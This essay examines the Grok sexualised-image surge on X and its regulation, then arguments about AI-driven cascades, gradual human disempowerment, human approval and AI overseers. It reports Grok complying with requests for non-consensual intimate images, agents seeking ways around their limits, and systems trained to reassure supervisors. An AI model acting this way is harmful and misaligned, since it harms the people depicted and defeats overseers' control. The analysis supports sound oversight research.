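X users can call on Grok by mentioning it in a reply, and it answers publicly in the same thread. It can also edit a photo that someone else has posted. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how this changed an existing form of abuse. Someone who wanted a sexualised fake of a real person used to need a suitable tool and a photo, then had to generate the picture in private and post it elsewhere. On X the tool, the photo and the audience were in one place, so a single reply was enough, and there was no longer a separate upload that a platform could check.

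Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025. That day Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many.

### How many images

Conger and colleagues took their totals from a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of all the images were sexualised pictures of women.

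The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) examined a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million Grok images. It used AI to help classify them and found that 65 per cent were sexualised, counting images of men and children as well as women. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports another count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who examined images from Grok's account over 24 hours in early January.

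| Source | Period | Sexualised images | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 9 days | At least 1.8 million, women only | 139 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | 3.0 million | 190 |
| Bloomberg | 24 hours | About 161,000 | 112 |

The Center's definition of a sexualised image affects its total far more than chance error, which is only about 1 per cent of the total with a sample of 20,000. The Center counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear. It did not see the requests or the original photos, so its total includes an unknown number of pictures whose subjects had consented or were already wearing very little.

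The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which implies about 23,000 in all, or one every 41 seconds. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls this "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's definition of a sexualised image was not a legal test.

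The average of 190 a minute also understates the rate during the surge. The two published totals imply that Grok posted only about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December. If 65 per cent of its images were sexualised throughout, it posted roughly 50 sexualised images a minute on those two days and 220 a minute afterwards. For comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted that many sexualised images in four or five hours, though a video takes more work to make.

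### From first complaints to the EU ban

| Date | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Journalists | First reports that Grok undresses women in photos |
| 2 January 2026 | French government | Ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 8–9 January | X | Limits image-making by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–16 January | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Block Grok temporarily |
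| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X | Announces that Grok's account will no longer put real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a formal investigation |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner | Finds that Grok broke privacy law |
| 1 August | Minnesota | Ban on "nudification" services takes effect |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sue SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
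| 2 December | European Union | Ban on nudification systems starts to apply |

The first restriction greatly reduced the number of images, but neither it nor the second covered Grok's separate app and website. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after both restrictions. They could analyse about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these, or 3 per cent, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a person and Grok had complied. In all but 57 of those 1,526, the user described the person as someone other than themselves.

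Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and had no data from before the restrictions, so the fall from 65 to 3 per cent does not measure how well the restrictions worked. Their figures do show that the abuse continued. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website. In September, a Canadian child-protection centre found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

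The national blocks came within about two weeks of the French complaint and ended between 21 January and 1 February, after X or xAI had promised or introduced safeguards. A government can block Grok quickly because it does not first need a finding against the company. But a block cuts off everyone who uses Grok for something else, and it does not stop users abroad from making sexualised images of the country's citizens.

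Ofcom also started quickly, opening its case a week after first contacting X. But it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and made no finding when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) on 14 October. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the case does not cover xAI and that British law limits what Ofcom can do about images made by standalone chatbots. Vergnolle reported on 3 December that the Commission's case was also undecided.

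xAI failed in court to block Minnesota's new ban on AI nudify apps, which carries fines of $500,000 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits against Musk's AI companies remained unresolved on 2 December. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

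### Images made during each delay

The steady-rate model can be used to estimate roughly how many sexualised images Grok produced during each delay. The table counts whole days from 2 January, when French ministers made the first complaint by a government. The lower figures use Conger and colleagues' rate of 200,000 sexualised images a day, and the higher ones use the Center's rate of 273,000.

| Response | Days after 2 January | Sexualised images at the estimated rate |
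|---|---|---|
| Ofcom contacts X | 3 | 0.6–0.8 million |
| X's first restriction | 7 | 1.4–1.9 million |
| First national block | 8 | 1.6–2.2 million |
| Ofcom opens its case | 10 | 2.0–2.7 million |
| X's second restriction | 12 | 2.4–3.3 million |
| European Commission opens its case | 24 | 4.8–6.6 million |
| EU ban applies | 334 | 67–91 million |

Only the first two rows estimate images that Grok probably made. The later rows show how many it would have made if X had done nothing and demand had stayed at its peak, which is hard to believe over 11 months. Even the second row's estimate is uncertain. It would fall to 1.1 million using Oh's count, or rise by about half a million if the period started on 31 December, when the press was already covering the trend. One to two million is a reasonable range for the week before X acted, but nobody knows how many of those images showed a real person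 who had not consented.

### Why matching fails and a switch works

Every image Grok makes is new, so the fingerprint matching that Facebook used after the Christchurch attack can catch only later copies. The harm to the person pictured may begin as soon as Grok posts the image, within moments of the request and before any removal team can respond.

However, Grok's images were much easier to control at the source than the Christchurch video. Thousands of people held copies of the video, on sites owned by many companies. Grok's images all came from one generator, and one group of companies ran that generator, the account that posted the images and the site where they appeared. The group could have switched off photo editing for everyone, as an exchange halts trading, without first deciding which requests were abusive.

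A less drastic measure would be to check each picture before Grok posts it. Fontana and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how often such a check would wrongly block pictures, although they built their detector for research. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. As an automatic block, the model would therefore have wrongly refused 1,117 of the other 48,515 pictures, or about one in 43. It missed few abusive cases in a test on 200 conversations. But three human reviewers did not always agree about what counted as intimate, and users would adapt to any filter.

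Limits on individual users would also help. Nine accounts made a fifth of the confirmed requests in the study, and 170 repeat requesters made 56 per cent. Suspending users after their first confirmed request would have prevented many of the later ones, at least until those users opened new accounts.

X was also slow to delete the images its own software had published. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct web address.

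### Machine speed or the company's choices

X spent almost all of its response time deciding what to do. The problem was easy to detect because Musk himself was posting Grok's pictures and journalists had described the problem seven months earlier. Unlike Knight Capital's engineers, X's staff did not have to search for a hidden fault, and the number of images fell sharply once X restricted the feature.

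Vergnolle argues that safeguards were deliberately left out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) takes its title from a similar allegation by the two US states.

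These are the views of a critic and of plaintiffs, and no court has yet accepted the states' claims. X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Users share the blame, but that does not explain why the editing feature stayed open to everyone for a week after the French complaint.

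Machine speed still mattered, because it determined how many images each day of delay added. Matching Grok's output by hand, at an hour per picture, would have taken more than 8,000 people working around the clock. A regulator that had to investigate first could not have acted before the first million images, but X's managers could have, so the oversight gap came mainly from their decisions.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

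The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, so this duty did not yet apply during the surge. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain now has a 48-hour limit too, while the EU has no fixed deadline. India shortened its limits to a matter of hours in 2026.

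At the estimated rates, Grok could post between 400,000 and 550,000 sexualised images within a single 48-hour deadline. The deadline also does little to stop an image from spreading. If reposts halve every 5.75 hours, as in the calculation for Community Notes, about 70 per cent of them are still to come after three hours, but less than 1 per cent after two days. That rate is for misleading posts, and intimate pictures may spread differently, but it suggests that a limit of a few hours could prevent much more sharing than one of two days. A shorter limit would also mean hastier checks, as with the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content.

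Every such deadline starts only when someone complains, so the person pictured usually has to find the image first. But even a slow deadline may help on X. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none within three weeks. But X quickly removed images that the researchers reported as copyright violations.

The EU's new ban covers systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and those sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second category could include a general-purpose tool such as Grok. A provider would then have to add safeguards before releasing the tool, without a victim having to find an image first. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another law, since it has yet to enforce the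 one that already required X to assess this risk.

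## From incidents to catastrophe: the argument and its critics

None of the incidents since 2010 came close to a catastrophe in which people permanently lost control of their economy or government. Some researchers nevertheless think that AI could turn failures of this kind into one. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI extends fast decision loops to decisions that people used to make.
2. Competition penalises whoever slows down.
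3. The loops are linked and tend to react alike.
4. Harm can become irreversible, or pile up, before institutions act.

If all four hold, an oversight gap could eventually open in which the damage is too great to repair.

### Who defends the premises

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to spread from trading and personal assistance to energy, transport and other critical infrastructure. Software is easy to copy and acts quickly, so networks of agents may be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people.

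The second premise follows from the advantage of speed. Competition already forces trading firms to use programs much faster than the people overseeing them, and Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt and act by themselves to beat those that wait for a human. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this to the whole economy in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and that states relying on people for defence or administration could fall behind those that give AI more power.

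The third premise has some experimental support, since Ross and colleagues measured how similar the errors of several LLMs are when they act as traders. Because leading models are expensive to build, most agents may end up running on a few of them and sharing the same weaknesses. Errors can also spread from one system to the next. In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. Its score fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the scores of current models may fall less.

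Deliberate attacks can spread in the same way. The survey cites work by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to spread them grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, it would reach a million in 20 steps.

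For the fourth premise, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws on research into complex systems to argue, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), that small disruptions can weaken a society until a modest shock sets off failures that reinforce one another. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise counts "runaway automation" among AI's "one-way doors", meaning changes that people cannot undo.

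These works are less independent than they look, because Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both co-wrote the 44-author survey by Hammond and colleagues. All three rely mainly on reasoning and examples, so they show how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is.

### A sudden cascade or a slow loss of influence

If the premises hold, catastrophe can follow in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is a sudden cascade, in which a failure spreads between systems faster than anyone can respond. The other is a slow loss of human influence, in which people hand over one decision after another, though each step is slow enough to stop.

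In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by 2040 years of manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment have worn down trust, and AI traders have made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets collapse, and riots and wars follow. This last stage happens quickly, but it is catastrophic only because of the damage that built up over the preceding years. Kasirzadeh calls this an accumulative risk, in contrast to a "decisive" one such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine.

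A simple calculation shows what this idea depends on. Suppose each disruption takes 10 points off a society's ability to cope, which starts at 100, and that a share r of the accumulated damage heals before the next disruption. The damage x after each one is then

x(n + 1) = (1 − r) · x(n) + 10

If each disruption does 10 points of damage and society repairs a fraction r of the total before the next one, the damage levels off at 10/r. If half is repaired each time, the total never exceeds 20 points. If only a tenth is repaired, the total approaches 100, reaching 90 after 22 disruptions. The shocks are the same size in both cases, so the difference comes from how much society recovers before the next one arrives. Faster decision loops could lower r just by making disruptions more frequent. But nobody knows what r is for a real society, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have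 to develop and test models of this kind.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence slowly, because economies and governments serve them partly out of dependence on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would go elsewhere. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries funded mainly by oil. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

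A firm might take a year to replace its lending staff with AI, and a ministry might take five to automate its benefit decisions. Managers, unions and voters would have plenty of time to object, but each step would save money and might improve the service. Output could keep growing throughout, so there would be no warning sign. A trading halt could interrupt a cascade, but it would do nothing to stop this gradual transfer of decisions to AI.

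### Most market crashes reversed

Critics of the cascade scenario can point out that fast failures have usually been short. The Flash Crash and the stock market's fall after the hacked AP tweet were both over within an hour and had little effect on the wider economy. Even in the run on Silicon Valley Bank, depositors kept their money.

One reply is that prices are unusually easy to reverse. A share that falls for no good reason is a bargain, so people have a motive to correct the error by buying it. Nobody profits in the same way from undoing a blackout, a riot or the publication of an intimate picture. Even in markets, Knight Capital did not regain its independence, and crypto traders whose positions the exchanges closed did not get them back when prices rose.

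A second reply is that these failures happened one at a time, while everything around them worked. The US government could guarantee SVB's deposits over a weekend because most other banks, the payment network and the government's own systems were running normally. A good record of recovering from isolated shocks is weaker evidence of an ability to recover from several at once.

The record is also short. If there have been ten large incidents and none led to catastrophe, we can rule out with 95 per cent confidence only a chance above 26 per cent per incident, because at 26 per cent there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of ten incidents passing without one. Few people think the chance is close to that high. Still, the objection has some force, because a proponent of the cascade has to explain how a market failure would lead to lasting harm elsewhere, and no incident so far has shown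 this. Kasirzadeh's scenario needs a deliberate attack on power grids to produce such harm.

Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that such a shock would be irreversible.

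### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the first premise. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building a product from it and getting people to use it, and expect the last stage to take decades. Electric generators brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years, because factories first had to change their layout and retrain their workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes could do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

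Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That finding is now more than two years old, but the Bank of England's 2026 survey also supports their argument, since few firms used agents for sensitive work such as executing trades.

Adoption can be much faster when a company adds AI to a service that people already use than when it has to redesign a factory first. Grok flooded X with images without any such redesign, and AI contributors were writing half of all visible Community Notes less than a year after X first allowed them.

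Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations either. They think the answer lies more in resilience, such as finding and repairing software flaws in hospitals and power companies, than in restricting which models companies may release. But they admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies.

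Other critics reject the prediction itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology.

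Slow adoption is a stronger objection to the cascade than to the gradual loss of human influence, which could easily take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gradual danger seriously. They consider growing inequality, concentrated power and weakened democracy more important than a machine takeover, but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

### Incentives and market structure

Speed may also be the wrong thing to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor think very fast reactions are irrelevant in most areas of work. Several of the cases fit this view. X took a week to restrict Grok because of decisions its managers made, and German drivers overpaid for petrol because pricing software reduced competition. SVB's depositors left unusually quickly partly because so many of them shared the same investors and held uninsured deposits.

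Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, mention an older example, the "Quant Meltdown" of August 2007. One or more large funds had to sell shares quickly, and the falling prices hurt many other funds that had no formal connection to them but happened to own similar shares. The losses built up over days.

The structure of a market can also determine whether AI traders calm or disturb it. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, which Aldridge and Krawciw describe, learning programs with imprecise information sometimes failed to coordinate and so steadied prices. In other market conditions, they learned to ride bubbles together. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that systemic risk depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms connect, distribute and supervise them.

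This objection also weakens the second premise, because governments can change incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, in which companies once competed by neglecting safety. That competition stopped when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo now leads, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and shut down.

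Proponents can accept nearly all of this objection. Bad incentives explain why a firm omits a safeguard, and speed determines how much harm its system can do each minute without one. Knight Capital had weak controls for years, but only a fast router could turn them into a ruinous loss in one morning. The argument that humans could slowly lose influence is itself about incentives, so the objection does not count against it.

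The historical examples are also less reassuring than they seem, since most of those industries had many fatal accidents before adequate rules were in place. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media has turned out worse than self-driving cars. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but when a feed spreads a rumour and people riot, even researchers cannot agree on how much the feed contributed, so it is hard to make anyone pay for the damage.

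### Fast systems that people already govern

Engineers have long controlled processes that no person could follow. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools do the fast work and people keep overall control. Power grids work similarly. When a tree falls on a line, a relay disconnects it in around a tenth of a second. Staff choose the relay's settings long beforehand and spend their day on slower decisions, such as which power stations should run tomorrow.

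The same approach could work for AI agents. An agent can have access only to the accounts it needs, take only actions that someone can reverse, and stop automatically when it passes a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor call these methods a middle way between trusting the AI completely and checking every action. A capital limit at Knight would have been one such method.

A market differs from a grid in two ways. First, traders may rush to sell before a halt, and an AI agent may look for a way around its limit, whereas installing a relay does not change how electricity behaves. Second, a grid has operators responsible for keeping the whole system in balance, but nobody is responsible for managing the connection between social media and share prices, or all the AI agents that might move deposits on the same night.

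Even well-designed grids sometimes fail in a way that resembles the Flash Crash. On 28 April 2025, generators in Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and most of Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Disconnecting can protect a generator but leave the rest of the grid worse off, much as trading firms protected themselves in 2010 by withdrawing from the market. But the power was back by the next morning, so the blackout also supports those who expect society to recover.

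Safe design is therefore possible, but someone has to fund and build it. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses when agents' behaviour passes a threshold, a return to earlier strategies, limits on how many agents interact, and staggered updates so that many models do not change at once. Financial firms are not close to having such safeguards. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it, according to Aldridge and Krawciw. In their LinkedIn poll, 88 per cent of finance professionals said they had no working framework for governing AI agents, but respondents chose whether to take part, so the result may not be representative.

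### Resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection to the slow scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in them slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people form movements, strike, vote governments out and refuse to use things. Such resistance could slow AI down, reverse its course or cause conflicts of its own.

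This is a serious gap, because a process with only reinforcing feedback will always end badly in theory. Temporary blocks on Grok and new bans on "nudification" tools show that governments can react within days or months when people are angry enough.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They argue that people might not notice or coordinate in time, because companies that gain from automation can use their profits to influence the governments and media that would resist it. Attempts to protect people can also weaken them. If a state supports workers who have lost their jobs to AI, those workers come to depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

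A strike works while an employer still needs workers, so resistance has less power once the jobs have gone. Outrage also needs visible victims. Grok's images produced millions of them, but a benefit office that becomes slightly harder to argue with each year may never cause a scandal. Jedlička's objection therefore makes the slow scenario less certain but doesn't rule it out. Resistance can also add to disruption, just as customers who fear a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička expects some of the worst disruption to come from people reacting to AI they believe is coming, whether or not it arrives.

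### Asking a person to approve

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that requiring a person to approve every action is a workable remedy for a machine that acts too fast. They argue that the person either approves actions without scrutiny or slows the system down so much that a less safe competitor wins.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, support the first half of that prediction. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to warn of a problem, students using it missed the problem more often than students without it. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

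Training helps, but not enough. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
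| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

When a suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists followed it or made another mistake more than half the time. They had only 50 images to assess, and nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day will see errors far less often and may pay less attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval every ten seconds and one request in 1,000 is harmful. In an eight-hour shift, the reviewer would see 2,880 requests, about three of them harmful, with only ten seconds to consider each. A reviewer as good as the experienced radiologists would let one or two of the harmful requests through.

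People who supervise real agents seem to stop approving every action. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. This works for code, where a programmer can usually undo a mistake, but it would not have helped anyone catch a bad order that reached the market in a millisecond.

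European law also does not require people to approve every action an AI system takes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for some systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces.

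Article 14 is among the rules the EU has postponed. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems used for listed high-risk purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products such as medical devices. The list does not include trading shares, ordering inventory or ranking social media posts, so the article would not have covered most of the loops in the cases above. It would cover some AI used as a safety component in electricity supply.

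A stop button also helps only if someone knows when to press it, a problem that Wiener described and Knight's staff faced. Human approval makes the most sense for decisions that are rare, large and hard to reverse, such as raising an agent's spending limit. A person can spend an hour on such a decision without losing much of the benefit of automation.

### Overseers that work at machine speed

If people are too slow to monitor these systems, another machine could do it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* argues that AI governance has to work at "software speed". Supervisors have begun to use AI, but mostly to read faster. The European Central Bank's banking supervisors, for example, have a tool called Athena that helps them search and analyse documents. Such tools can shorten an investigation, but they don't intervene in a running process. They also cannot make supervisors act on what they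 already know, and the failure to do so was the main problem at SVB.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann want the authorities to go further by building their own AI systems and connecting them directly to those of financial firms. A supervisor could then test how each firm's system would respond to, say, a 10 per cent fall in share prices. If the tests showed that twenty funds would each sell $200 million of shares, the supervisor would have advance warning of a possible $4 billion sale that no person approving trades at a single fund could see.

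Their other main proposal is central bank lending that starts automatically when certain conditions are met. Officials now usually decide on emergency loans case by case, which may take too long if a crisis develops in minutes or hours. Like a trading halt, automatic lending moves the decision to a calmer time. It also has a similar weakness, because banks that know exactly when help will arrive may take more risks, and a badly chosen trigger could cause loans to go to the wrong bank.

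The direct links would be only as useful as the answers are reliable. An LLM may respond differently in a test than in a crisis, and a firm could train its program to give reassuring answers.

The most basic problem is that an AI overseer may share the errors of the AI it watches. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human review of complex AI decisions may depend on more AI. Suppose one in 1,000 of a trading agent's decisions is harmful. If an AI checker misses a tenth of these, whatever their cause, one decision in 10,000 is harmful and gets through. But if half of the agent's errors come from blind spots that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 55 per cent. About one decision in 1,800 is then harmful and gets through. A second checker with the same blind spots would hardly help, because the two together would still miss 50.5 per cent even if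 their other misses were independent.

One way to avoid this is to use an overseer that works differently. Aldridge and Krawciw propose an alarm that measures how closely a trading strategy's decisions track its costs, and compares this with the level when the firm approved the strategy. The alarm needs only records of costs and decisions, so it can run continuously without information about how the strategy works. A false news story that misleads an LLM would not affect the alarm in the same way, though the alarm could miss a bad decision that left the statistics unchanged. So far they have tested it only on artificial data.

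Fast overseers still create work for people. An alarm that checks a million actions a day and is wrong once in 1,000 times produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each one stops trading, the firm will soon turn the alarm off. If one person reviews them all instead, they have about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and will probably start approving most of the flagged actions without looking.
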